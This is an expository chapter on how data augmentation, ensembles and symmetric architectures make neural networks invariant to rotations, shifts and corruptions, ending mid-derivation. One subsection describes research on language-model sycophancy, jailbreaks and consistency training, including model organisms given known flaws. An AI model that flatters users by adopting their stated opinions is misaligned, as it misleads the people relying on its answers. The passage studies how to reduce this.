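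Real data are seldom exactly symmetric. Suppose that a laboratory always mounts tissue samples with the long side horizontal. Models that differ only on tilted samples then have the same training loss under ERM, but adding rotated copies of the samples gives them different losses. In this case, augmentation shrinks the set of acceptable models because it adds a requirement that the training distribution does not contain.

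Requiring invariance can add error. Chen and colleagues bound the added error by a term proportional to the Wasserstein distance between the original and the transformed data, which is the least average distance the examples would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The bound describes the worst case, and a model flexible enough to handle both horizontal and tilted samples may have no added error. But if the best parameters for the augmented data differ from the best ones for the original data, augmentation introduces a bias that more data won't remove. Suppose the plain estimate has a squared error of 1/n with n examples, and augmentation halves this but adds a squared bias of 0.0025. Augmentation then reduces the total error with fewer than 200 examples and increases it with more.

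Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, analyse the same conflict with information theory. They bound the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's expected loss on the original distribution and its loss on the augmented training set. In the simplest case the developer chooses among |W| candidate models, using m examples with n sampled copies of each from a group of |G| transformations, and the bound is

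$$|\text{gap}|\le R\left(\sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_{\text{aug}})}+\sqrt{\frac{2\log|W|}{m}}+\sqrt{\frac{2\log|G|}{n}}\right)$$

R limits how widely the loss can vary. The first term measures how far the augmented distribution P_aug differs from the original P, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the two are identical. The second term reflects how much the chosen model depends on the particular training examples, and the third reflects how much it depends on the particular transformations drawn. More examples and more copies shrink the last two terms but leave the first unchanged.

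Bouyahia and colleagues measure the strength of an augmentation by its "group diameter". For each input, they average the distance by which the transformations move it, then take the largest of these averages as the diameter. Weak transformations do little to stop a model from memorising single examples. Strong ones do more, but they also shift the distribution further from the original data and increase sensitivity to which transformations were drawn, so Bouyahia and colleagues conclude that a moderate strength is best.

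The calculations support the drawback of augmentation more clearly than the benefit. In one example, the algorithm estimates the mean of normally distributed data from copies with added noise. For one-dimensional data, with 100 examples, ten copies of each and no other randomness in the algorithm, raising the variance of the noise from zero to that of the data increases the shift term from 0 to about 0.44R but reduces the term for dependence on single examples by less than 0.1%. In tests on small images of digits and clothing, the estimated bound rose throughout as rotations and shifts became stronger, and the shift term dominated. A developer therefore cannot use the bound to decide which moderate strength to choose.

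It also measures success on the original distribution. Bouyahia and colleagues note that the shift term vanishes if the developer measures success on the augmented distribution instead. Tilted samples may distort the training data or prepare the model for deployment, depending on how the next laboratory mounts its slides.

### Comparing two outputs directly

A consistency penalty imposes the invariance without reference to the label. It adds to the ordinary loss a charge for any difference between the outputs for an input and its transformed copy:

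$$\hat R(h)+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{T\sim Q}\Big[d\big(h(x_i),\,h(T(x_i))\big)\Big]$$

Here d measures the difference and λ sets the price. Augmentation with a squared loss already contains a similar charge. If h̄(x) is the model's average output over the transformed copies of x, then

$$\mathbb{E}_T\big[(h(T(x))-y)^2\big]=\big(\bar h(x)-y\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}_T\,h(T(x))$$

The first part pulls the average output towards the label, and the second penalises differences among the copies' outputs. The relative weight of the two parts is fixed, whereas λ lets a developer increase the penalty on those differences separately.

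The two methods treat scores and decisions differently. Suppose a lesion is malignant and the classifier reports malignancy when its score, the probability it assigns to malignancy, exceeds 0.5. The augmented loss below is the usual classification loss, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label, averaged over the two photographs. The penalty is the squared difference between their scores.

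| Score, upright | Score, rotated | Augmented loss | Penalty | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.1225 | Both right |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.0004 | One right, one wrong |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0 | Both wrong |

The penalty is largest in the first row, where the diagnosis is correct at both angles, and almost zero in the second, where the diagnosis changes with the camera angle. This is because the penalty pulls scores together without taking account of the decision threshold or the correct label. Augmentation pulls each score towards the correct label, so decisions become consistent to the extent that they become correct. Neither method guarantees that a decision will stay the same when the angle changes.

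The penalty doesn't require labels, so a developer can also apply it to photographs from a clinic that supplied no diagnoses. The developer still has to combine it with an ordinary loss, because a model that gives every photograph the same score has zero penalty. Bouyahia and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which an explicit invariance penalty improved generalisation, and a later proof that it does so for linear regression and two-layer networks.

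### What augmentation leaves free

The augmented loss depends only on the model's outputs at transformed training examples, so two models that agree on those examples have the same loss however much they differ elsewhere. In practice, augmentation also constrains behaviour near those examples, because similar inputs usually get similar outputs. Whether the invariance extends beyond the augmented range has to be tested experimentally.

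The loss also does not determine how a network produces an invariant output. To investigate this, Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, tested individual layers for equivariance. Each layer of an image network turns its input into a stack of feature maps, each recording where in the picture some pattern occurs. They transformed an image, computed its feature maps, and correlated each one with the transformed maps of the original image. They counted a high correlation with any map in the stack as equivariance.

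One study trained a 44-layer network on CIFAR-10 with various augmentations and measured its response to shifts of 1 to 16 pixels. Random crops, which move the object within the frame, made the features more equivariant from the middle layers onwards, as did RandAugment, which applies a random mixture of changes. Horizontal flips had no significant effect, and CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another, lowered equivariance in the middle layers.

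Rotation gave a different result in an experiment by Bruintjes and colleagues, who trained a seven-layer network on three versions of a set of handwritten digits, without 0, 1, 6 and 8. The first version left the digits upright. The second turned each digit once, before training, by a random multiple of 90 degrees and kept its label. In the third, the label gave both the digit and its rotation, so the network had to distinguish the angles. The early and middle features were about equally equivariant in all three cases, and differences appeared only late in the network. A network trained to ignore rotation can therefore become invariant mostly near its output, so its early layers may not provide that invariance if a team reuses them for another task.

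Network size also affects equivariance. Of four networks that differed only in width, the narrower ones had more equivariant features along the way, although all four ended up with similar amounts. Bruintjes and colleagues suspect that a small network needs a more efficient representation.

### Ensembles of augmented networks

Averaging the predictions of many networks trained with data augmentation can produce a symmetry that the individual networks lack. In *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, Gerken and Kessel (2024) study ensembles of networks that differ only in their random starting parameters. They prove that the mean prediction is exactly equivariant throughout training and for every input, including those outside the training distribution.

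The proof uses the fact that infinitely wide networks are mathematically tractable. If X is the list of augmented training inputs, Y their labels, η the learning rate and t the training time, the mean prediction for an input x is

$$\bar f_t(x)=\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\eta\,\Theta(X,X)\,t}\big)\,Y$$

The neural tangent kernel Θ(x, x′) describes how strongly training on x′ changes the output at x. In a fully connected network, it stays the same when both inputs are rotated together, because the random starting parameters favour no orientation on average. Rotating x alone therefore has the same effect as rotating all the training inputs the opposite way. The training set already contains every rotation of every example, with the same label, so this only reorders the examples and leaves the prediction unchanged. However, a single network starts from one set of parameters, which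 does favour some orientations, and training need not remove this effect on inputs far from the data.

The theorem assumes infinitely wide networks, an average over all possible starting parameters, a squared loss, and a finite group of transformations, all of which are applied to every example. Gerken and Kessel derive bounds for relaxing two of these assumptions. If the average is over a finite number of networks, halving its permitted deviation from the ideal mean takes about four times as many. For continuous rotations, the error shrinks as the training angles become more closely spaced. Gerken and Kessel give no bound for networks of finite width. The theory also requires the same training set throughout, so it does not cover the usual practice of drawing new random transformations for every update.

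Gerken and Kessel tested how much of the invariance remains in networks and ensembles of realistic size. In their first experiment, networks predicted the energy of an Ising model, here a 5 × 5 grid of tiny magnets that each point up (+1) or down (−1). The energy depends on which neighbours point the same way, so turning the grid by 90 degrees doesn't change the energy. They trained ensembles of 100 to 10,000 networks on all four rotations, then tested them on grids filled with random numbers that were typically around 20 in size instead of ±1. They measured how much the predicted energy varied between rotations, relative to a typical energy. The variation was about 0.8% for the mean prediction of large ensembles of wide networks and 82% for individual networks.

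In another experiment, convolutional networks were trained to classify pictures of clothing rotated to 16 angles, then tested on handwritten digits, which belong to none of their categories. An ensemble of 100 networks gave the same answer as for the unrotated digit at 15.2 of the 16 angles on average. A single network trained with augmentation averaged 12.8. A network designed to be symmetric averaged 15.1, short of 16 because rotating a pixel grid by angles that aren't multiples of 90 degrees introduces small errors. In an experiment on microscope images of bowel tissue, even an ensemble of five was more consistent than its members on artificial off-distribution inputs.

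The theorem gives no guarantee for a single network, which is what most developers deploy. The 82% is a case of underspecification, because networks trained on the same fully augmented data treated rotations of unfamiliar grids very differently. Deploying the ensemble restores the symmetry but multiplies the compute for each prediction by the number of members. For a small group such as these four rotations, developers can instead run one network on every rotation of the input and average the outputs, which takes less compute. Both methods predict the same energy, or nearly the same, for all four rotations of an unfamiliar grid, but that energy may still be wrong.

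## Whether invariance learned through augmentation extends beyond the augmented range

A company might train a classifier of road signs on photographs tilted by up to 15 degrees. On the road, a collision may have left a sign leaning at 40 degrees, or the camera may be out of focus. The training set may contain only a few photographs of rare signs. The car may also drive at night, although all the photographs show daylight. The invariance would therefore have to extend to stronger transformations of the same kind, to other kinds of transformation, to classes with few examples, and to inputs unlike the training data.

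Augmentation often produces only partial invariance even inside the augmented range. Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, trained an 18-layer image classifier on small photographs in 100 categories, with and without random rotations of up to 15 degrees, shifts of up to 5% and size changes of up to 10%. They then applied the same range of changes to test pictures and scored how well the spatial organisation of the network's features stayed the same, with 1 for perfect agreement. In the deepest layer, augmentation raised the score from about 0.28 to 0.41. (The classifier's final answers may be steadier than its features.)

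### Larger changes of the same kind

The best-known experiments outside the augmented range test changes in size and position. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) took six ImageNet classifiers trained with random crops, which presented each photograph at many positions and sizes. They shifted 1,000 test images by one pixel, which no person would notice, and counted how often the top prediction changed.

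When the test pictures were cropped the same way as in training, a one-pixel change altered the answers of three of the networks 6% to 7% of the time. When Azulay and Weiss shrank the pictures to about 100 pixels and placed them on a black background, the rate for the same networks was 18% to 20%. It approached 30% for some combinations of network and procedure. The rate also varied with the size of the embedded picture, from about 10% at around 220 pixels, close to the networks' standard input size, to about 30% at around 100 pixels in the more modern networks. The networks had therefore learned to ignore position mainly at familiar sizes.

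Azulay and Weiss trained networks on CIFAR-10 with no augmentation, with images shrunk and shifted on a black background, or with images enlarged and cropped. Each augmentation helped mainly within the range of transformations it covered. They explain this by distinguishing two kinds of recogniser, both of which can reach zero training loss. A fully invariant recogniser gives the same output for any pattern and its shifted copy, whereas a partially invariant one does so only for patterns that resemble the training data.

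The experiments show that a network trained on many positions hasn't necessarily learned to ignore position in general. But these networks are old, and the experiments don't show how well the sign company's classifier, trained on tilts of up to 15 degrees, will do at 20 or 40.

### From one corruption to another

Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained 50-layer networks from scratch on distorted ImageNet photographs in 16 categories. Networks trained on a single distortion far outperformed people on it, but the benefit rarely carried over to other distortions. Transfer failed most clearly between salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel. The two look much alike to a person, but a network trained on either one did little better than guessing on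 the other.

Adding more distortions to the training data did not solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues trained two further networks, each on eight kinds of image, leaving out only one of the two noises. Both networks reached high accuracy on the kinds of image they had trained on. On the missing noise, accuracy was 11% to 14%, compared with about 6% for guessing and above 70% for a network trained on that noise.

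Three years later, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found a pattern in when robustness transfers. They described a transformation t by its average effect on the features that a trained network computes from a picture:

$$\phi(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big]$$

Here f̂(x) is the list of numbers in the network's last hidden layer. The distance from an augmentation scheme to a corruption is the distance from the corruption's average φ to the nearest φ among 100,000 transformations drawn from the scheme. The measure uses the nearest φ because a network needs only a few similar examples in training. When Mintun and colleagues mixed impulse noise (bright and dark specks) with motion blur in training, error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of impulse noise was almost zero.

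Researchers trained a network with each of the 512 subsets of nine simple augmentations and tested it on 15 corruptions. For 12 of these corruptions, the rank correlation between the network's error and the distance from its augmentations to the corruption exceeded 0.6. For example, a scheme that shifted pictures and overlaid the copies helped against motion blur, which it resembles, although training contained no blur.

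If similarity explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C, the usual benchmark. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and selected the ten least similar to ImageNet-C's. They set the strengths so that the new set was about as hard as ImageNet-C for a network trained with ordinary augmentation. The table gives error rates and the improvement over that network in percentage points.

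| Augmentation | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on dissimilar corruptions | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of a picture, and AugMix, which blends several common transformations, performed equally well on ImageNet-C. On the new set of dissimilar corruptions, AugMix kept about 60% of its gain and Patch Gaussian about an eighth. A broad mixture of transformations is more likely to include one similar to a new corruption. Even the best scheme cut the error by 31 points on one regular noise pattern but by only about two on dark sparkles. Several robust models that did not rely mainly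 on augmentation showed no consistent decline on the new set, which suggests that it was not simply harder.

The two noises in the Geirhos experiment show that a developer cannot judge this similarity by eye. The feature distance can also fail. It placed one speckle-like noise far from every corruption in ImageNet-C, yet every augmentation tested on ImageNet reduced the error on that noise.

A network may also learn invariance to a transformation that was not in the augmentation, because the training photographs vary in that way. In *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021) compared the features of trained and untrained networks on ImageNet. Training increased invariance to changes in appearance such as brightness, with or without the standard crops and flips, and decreased invariance to rotation and shear. The crops slightly increased invariance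 to shifts and barely affected invariance to size. Invariance to a transformation outside the augmentation is therefore weak evidence that the augmentation's effect has transferred, unless the developer also trains a network without the augmentation for comparison.

Unlike the models that scored near chance in 2018, the best current models rivalled people on most of the unfamiliar distortions in the LAION-C experiments described earlier. They differ from the older models in size, architecture and training data as well as augmentation, so their success does not show that augmentation itself now transfers further. Augmentation remains a dominant approach to corruption robustness, according to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026).

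### From common classes to rare ones

Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, tested whether networks apply invariances learned from common classes to rare ones. For example, a change of lighting affects a photograph of a rare road sign in much the same way as one of a stop sign, so a network that has seen thousands of stop signs in all kinds of light could apply what it learned to the rare sign. On data sets in which a few classes have most of the examples, networks were much less invariant on the small classes. Rebalancing the data so that small classes counted for more in training did not remove the difference. Using a generative model to learn the variation from the data and produce new variants of the rare examples helped.

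When a developer can simulate the transformation, the obvious remedy is to apply it to every class. Changes such as different backgrounds or poses are hard to simulate, so the difficulty remains for them. Bouchacourt and colleagues also found that the transformations that account for most of the variation within an ImageNet class differ from class to class. A variation learned from one class may therefore be the wrong one for another.

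Kernel theory explains why a network may fail to extend a symmetry in this way. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, use it to study when a symmetry seen on some classes can extend to others. The previous section gave the mean prediction of infinitely wide networks. After long training, it becomes

$$\bar f(x)=\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,Y$$

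The formula's prediction for a new picture x depends on the training labels Y and the similarities Θ between pictures. It reflects the fact that two pictures show the same object at different angles only to the extent that the kernel already treats them as similar.

For example, a model could be trained on photographs of a mug and a jug at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, with the jug at 270 degrees left out. Mugs are labelled +1 and jugs −1. Each picture has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0.6 to the picture of the other object at the same angle.

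| Same object, different angle | Different object, different angle | Prediction for the missing jug |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.60 (jug) |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | +0.59 (mug) |

In the first row, the three other views of the jug together outweigh the mug at 270 degrees. In the second, turning an object changes the picture so much that its other views provide almost no information, so the mug at the same angle determines the answer. The training set contains the mug at all four angles in both cases, but the predictor does not learn from them how a jug looks when turned. To be classified correctly, the missing view has to resemble the available views of its own class strongly enough, by the network's measure of similarity, to outweigh its resemblance to other classes. This is easier when the training angles are close together and when the classes look very different from each other.

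The formula assumes that the similarity measure stays fixed during training, but a network of ordinary width can change its features as it learns. The theory therefore explains how a network can fail, but it does not prove that every real network must fail.

### Measuring invariance on unfamiliar inputs

Azulay and Weiss measured how typical ordinary, undistorted ImageNet test pictures were by comparing each with its ten most similar training pictures. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the network's answer for close-ups in the style that photographers prefer, but it did so nearly 30% of the time for the least typical pictures, such as a dog in the distance among other objects. All these pictures had gone through the same cropping procedure as the training data.

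Shifting by whole pixels is a coarse test. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measure the rate at which a model starts to violate a symmetry as the transformation begins. Let R_t rotate a picture by an angle t. For an equivariant model, rotating the input and then rotating the output back should give the original output at every t. The Lie derivative is the rate of change of that result at t = 0:

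$$\mathcal{L}f(x)=\frac{d}{dt}\Big|_{t=0}R_t^{-1}f(R_t x)$$

For an invariance, the output does not need to be rotated back, so the expression is the derivative of f(R_t x) with respect to t. The local equivariance error is the average squared length of this derivative over a data set, divided by the number of outputs. Software can compute it without labels, using the same automatic differentiation that supplies gradients in training.

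A classifier can be locally invariant at one orientation and still change its output under larger rotations. For example, if its score for a sign rotated by angle t is 0.5 + 0.4 cos(4t), the slope at the upright position is zero, but at 45 degrees the score has fallen from 0.9 to 0.1. Gruver and colleagues prove that a zero derivative at every possible input, including all the rotated ones, would imply exact symmetry for rotations and other transformations that build up continuously, but a small average local error on upright photographs implies much less.

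Across 410 image classifiers, more accurate models tended to have lower error for shifts, rotations and shear, largely regardless of architecture. But this error was higher on ImageNet test images than on training images, and higher still on microscope images of tissue and photographs of the retina. The gaps were similar for convolutional networks and transformers. The medical images are a realistic test because developers often start medical classifiers from models trained on ImageNet.

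Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, reached a more favourable conclusion, though they describe the transfer to unfamiliar data as mild. They trained ten copies of an ordinary network on handwritten digits rotated to random angles, and ten copies of a network designed for rotations in steps of 45 degrees. For each test picture, they computed the features at all eight angles and measured how far these lay from their average, relative to the typical distance between different pictures. On a range of unfamiliar data, the augmented networks' features were much more invariant than those of untrained networks and only slightly less invariant than those of the specially designed ones.

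The two findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Gruver and colleagues compared the same trained networks on familiar and unfamiliar data and found that symmetry declined on the unfamiliar data. Kvinge and colleagues compared trained and untrained networks on unfamiliar data and found that some invariance remained. In Gerken and Kessel's clothing experiment, single augmented networks kept much, but not all, of their invariance on unfamiliar digits, which is consistent with both findings.

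Kvinge and colleagues found that untrained networks were the most invariant when judged by their final category probabilities, probably because they gave similar outputs for every picture. A low violation rate on unfamiliar data can therefore mean that a model hardly responds to the input. Dividing by the typical difference between pictures, as their feature measure does, guards against this.

### Turbulence as a source of rotated examples

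Turbulent flow data already contain some of the augmentation, because eddies occur in many orientations and obey the same physical laws in all of them. McConkey, Balla and colleagues (2026), in *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks*, trained networks to reconstruct a detailed velocity field from a version with a quarter of the resolution in each direction. They used data from a simulated flow between two walls. The eddies have strongly preferred directions near the walls and weaker preferences in the middle of the channel, though even there the flow is not isotropic (statistically the same in every direction).

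McConkey and colleagues tested the 24 rotations that map a cube onto itself, because these move grid points exactly onto grid points. The equivariance error is the average difference between the results of rotating before and after reconstruction. They trained each network on 1,500 samples. The more turbulent flow had a Reynolds number (the usual measure of turbulence) about five times that of the other flow.

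| Training region | Test flow | Error without augmentation (×10⁻³) | Error with augmentation (×10⁻³) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | Same flow, later times | 3.4 | 2.0 | 41% |
| Middle | More turbulent flow | 4.7 | 3.0 | 36% |
| Middle | Near the wall | 8.0 | 4.6 | 43% |
| Near the wall | Same flow, later times | 17 | 5.5 | 68% |
| Near the wall | More turbulent flow | 17 | 6.3 | 63% |
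| Near the wall | Middle | 8.5 | 2.8 | 67% |

Without augmentation, the network trained in the middle of the channel had a fifth of the error of the one trained near the wall when each was tested on its own region. The error fell with more samples, and it fell faster in the middle than near the wall. Adding rotated copies reduced it further, most of all near the wall, where the data varied least.

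The last column shows that augmentation removed about the same share of the error on unfamiliar flows as on familiar ones, even where the total error more than doubled. This is among the strongest evidence that a learned equivariance can extend to new inputs, but the conditions were favourable because the test flows came from the same equations and the symmetry holds exactly in all of them. Augmentation also had no effect on detail finer than the input contained. The network has to generate that detail itself, and the error there rose to a sharp peak.

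### Cues that a language model should ignore

A language model may change its answer to a question because the user adds "I believe the answer is B". Developers call this tendency to adopt a user's opinion sycophancy. Consistency training treats such a cue as a transformation that the model should ignore. In the simplest version, the developer records the model's response to the question without the cue, then trains the model to give the same response when the cue is added. This is augmentation with the model's own earlier response as the label, so the developer doesn't need to know the right answer.

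Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, tested nine ways of biasing a model's written reasoning. Training against one of them also reduced biased reasoning across the other eight. The early image experiments seldom found such transfer to other kinds of transformation. The method requires a version of the prompt without the biasing cue, which some biases don't allow. For example, a multiple-choice question always lists its options in some order.

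Consistency training also works on a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and Kurzeja, 2025) tested two forms, one that matches the model's responses and one that matches its internal activations. The two reduced sycophancy equally well, but matching responses did better against jailbreaks, in which special text surrounds a request that the model should refuse.

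Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared four forms of consistency training on two small open models, with 2 and 8 billion parameters. During training, the cue came before the answer options. The training usually reduced cue following substantially for cues in that position and much less for cues placed after the options. In the larger model, the effect depended least on position for the method that matches how often the model gives each answer over repeated samples.

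A model can therefore become more resistant to a new kind of bias and still be swayed by the old cue when it appears a few lines later. The studies used different models and tests, so they do not settle whether the type of bias or the position of the cue matters more. Still, a requirement to ignore a user's opinion has to cover where the opinion appears as well as how the user phrases it.

Gupta and colleagues also found that correct cues lost about as much influence as wrong ones. This follows from the invariance requirement, because a model that ignores a cue must ignore it even when it is right. If the model alone answers 70% of questions correctly and the user's guesses are right 80% of the time, ignoring the guesses can lower accuracy. A developer who wants the model to follow correct guesses and resist wrong ones needs training that distinguishes the two.

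Two responses can agree and both be wrong. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent, cites experiments by Africa and Mani in which consistency training amplified sycophancy. Those experiments used model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a known flaw.

### Holding out whole transformations

Mintun and colleagues propose treating transformations as developers already treat examples, with augmentations as the training set and corruptions as the test set. Both sets are small. ImageNet-C has 15 kinds of corruption, and several augmentation schemes combine only about ten basic transformations. A developer who adjusts the augmentation until the score on those 15 corruptions improves may only have fitted it to them. The sign company could instead train on tilt and noise, use blur to choose among augmentation schemes, and keep glare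 and fog for the final test.

Similarity between corruptions is a reasonable guide to which augmentations are worth adding, and a broad mixture is likely to work better than a narrow one. Developers still need the final test, because the schemes in the table above kept anywhere from an eighth to two thirds of their gains on dissimilar corruptions. Some invariance also tends to carry over to unfamiliar inputs, and the evidence for this is strongest when the symmetry holds exactly for those inputs too, as in turbulence. The evidence does not let a developer safely assume the same for stronger transformations, rare classes or new positions of a cue. The company would have to photograph leaning signs at 20, 30 and 40 degrees, and report the violation rate for rare signs separately because thousands of stop signs would obscure it in a combined rate.

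## Building a symmetry into the architecture

Suppose a developer has two measurements of an unknown function, y = 1 at x = 1 and y = 4 at x = 2, and knows that the sign of x makes no difference. Augmentation adds the mirrored points at −1 and −2 with the same values of y. The polynomials of degree five or less that pass through all four points are

$$f(x)=x^2+(x^2-1)(x^2-4)(p+qx)$$

for any numbers p and q, because the product is zero at every training point. At x = 3 the prediction is 9 + 40p + 120q, and at x = −3 it is 9 + 40p − 120q. All these polynomials have zero augmented loss, but their predictions for 3 and −3 differ by 240q, and the data leave q completely free.

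The developer could instead allow only even functions, those with f(−x) = f(x). This forces q to be zero, so the predictions for x and −x agree everywhere, including far from the data. But f(3) is still 9 + 40p, which can be any number.

A symmetric architecture restricts a neural network in the same way. If G is a group of transformations, the architecture guarantees that

$$f(gx)=f(x)\quad\text{for every } g\in G \text{ and every } x$$

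whatever values the parameters take. The equation follows from how the network computes its output, so training cannot break it and the source of x is irrelevant. That is why the invariance also holds off-distribution. Gerken and Kessel's single augmented networks had no such guarantee, and their predictions for unfamiliar magnet grids changed with rotation. Developers have three main ways to build an exactly symmetric network.

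### Layers that commute with the group

An ordinary convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and records how well it matches the pixels at each position. For an image F and a filter ψ, the result at position x is

$$[F\star\psi](x)=\sum_y F(y)\,\psi(y-x)$$

Shifting the image by t replaces F(y) with F(y − t). Renaming y − t as y turns the sum into the original result at position x − t. Shifting the image and then filtering it therefore gives the same map as filtering first and then shifting, which means the two operations commute.

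Rotation does not commute with an ordinary convolution. A filter for vertical edges stops responding once a quarter turn has made the edges horizontal. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, solved this by using every filter at several angles. For quarter turns, the network works as follows:

1. The first layer applies each filter at four angles and stores four feature maps. Turning the image by 90 degrees turns each map and moves it one place along in the cycle of four.
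2. Filters in later layers span all four maps. The layer again applies each filter in four versions, turning it and moving its parts along the cycle.
3. Between these layers, the activation function changes each number separately, so it makes no difference whether the numbers move before or after this step.
4. At the end, the network averages over all positions and all four maps. The average doesn't depend on their order, so the output is invariant.

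Because every layer commutes with the rotation, the whole chain of layers does too. Making the features invariant from the start would lose too much information because, as Cohen and Welling point out, a network cannot check whether the parts of an object are arranged correctly if its features have already discarded the parts' positions and angles. *Theoretical Aspects of Group Equivariant Neural Networks* (Esteves, 2020) reviews Kondor and Trivedi's theorem that a network has this kind of equivariance if and only if it has a convolutional structure.

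Imposing some symmetries on every layer is too restrictive. For example, the laws of fluid flow stay the same when a constant velocity is added to the whole flow. An activation function σ that respects this symmetry must satisfy σ(u + c) = σ(u) + c for every c, so it must be a straight line of slope one. Wang, Walters and Yu (2020) prove in *Incorporating Symmetry into Deep Dynamics Models for Improved Generalization* that a convolutional network with such layers can only compute a linear function plus a constant. They avoid this by subtracting the mean from each patch before the layer and adding it back afterwards.

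### Averaging a model over the group

A developer can also leave the network as it is and average its outputs over all transformed copies of the input:

$$\bar f(x)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}f(gx)$$

Transforming the input by h changes the terms from f(gx) to f(ghx). Because gh runs through the whole group as g does, the sum has the same terms in a different order. For an equivariance, the developer undoes each transformation on the output before averaging. In the polynomial example, averaging f(x) and f(−x) removes q and keeps p.

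To average its output exactly over a symmetry group, a network must run once for every member of the group at each prediction. This takes four runs for quarter turns and 3,628,800 for the possible orderings of ten atoms. *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* (2024) notes that exact averaging becomes intractable for large groups. For shapes that can rotate and move freely in space, the sum becomes an integral over six dimensions.

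*Frame Averaging for Invariant and Equivariant Network Design* (2021) reduces the computation by averaging over a small set of transformations, called a frame, computed from the input. The frame must transform with the input, so that F(gx) = gF(x). For translations, one transformation is enough, because subtracting the mean position centres any object. For rotations and reflections, *Frame Averaging for Equivariant Shape Space Learning* (2021) uses the axes along which the points of a shape spread most, which turn with the shape. Each of the three axes can point either way, so there are normally eight cases to average.

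### Turning each input to a standard pose

Reducing the frame to a single member gives the method known as canonicalization. It first estimates the input's pose c(x), such as the angle at which an object lies, then undoes that pose, runs an ordinary network on the result and, for an equivariance, applies the pose to the output. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) gives the formula as

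$$\phi(x)=c(x)\cdot f\big(c(x)^{-1}x\big)$$

If rotating the input x by g also rotates the estimated pose c(x) by g, so that c(gx) = g·c(x), then c(gx)⁻¹gx = c(x)⁻¹x, and the network receives the same input for gx as for x. The network therefore need not have been trained with symmetry in mind. However, *CP$^2$* (2025) notes that the guarantee requires the pose estimate to be equivariant.

*Improved Canonicalization for Model Agnostic Equivariance* (2024) uses an ordinary network to estimate an image's orientation. The method applies every rotation in the group to the image, scores each version by comparing the network's output with a fixed reference vector, and uses the scores to select one. Rotating the original image only reorders the versions, so the method selects the same one.

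The method has trouble with symmetric inputs. A square looks the same after a quarter turn g, so gx = x and c(x) would have to equal g·c(x), which is impossible. This doesn't affect an invariant output, because the equally valid poses produce the same picture. An equivariant output needs a weaker definition of equivariance that exempts symmetric inputs.

Nearly symmetric inputs cause a different problem. If a program aligns a molecule by its longest axis and two axes are almost equally long, a slight vibration can change which one is longer. The standard pose then jumps by 90 degrees, and the predicted energy may jump too, even though the prediction is still invariant to rotation. *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) notes that earlier learned methods don't guarantee continuity and proposes a method that preserves it.

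### What exact symmetry guarantees

Wang and colleagues bound the error that an equivariant model f can make on a transformed input. Let y be the correct output for x, and let g be a rotation. By the triangle inequality,

$$|gy-f(gx)|\le|gy-g f(x)|+|g f(x)-f(gx)|$$

Rotation preserves lengths, so the first term on the right is the error on the original input. The second is the equivariance error, which is zero if the symmetry is exact. The model then has the same error on every rotated copy as on the original, however large that error is.

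Wang and colleagues also prove that augmentation adds nothing to an exactly equivariant network. Assume that the loss stays the same when the prediction and the label turn together. Then for every parameter setting θ,

$$\ell\big(f_\theta(gx),gy\big)=\ell\big(g f_\theta(x),gy\big)=\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)$$

The first step uses the network's equivariance, and the second uses the symmetry of the loss. Losses that are equal for every θ also have equal gradients, so training on the rotated copy changes the parameters exactly as training on the original does. For an even polynomial, the added point at −1 only repeats the condition at 1.

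How much accuracy is there to gain? Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, answer this by splitting any function f into its group average f̄, which is symmetric, and a remainder f⊥ = f − f̄, which averages to zero over the group. If the inputs have a symmetric distribution, the two parts are orthogonal, meaning that the average of their product is zero. If the true function is also symmetric, it follows that

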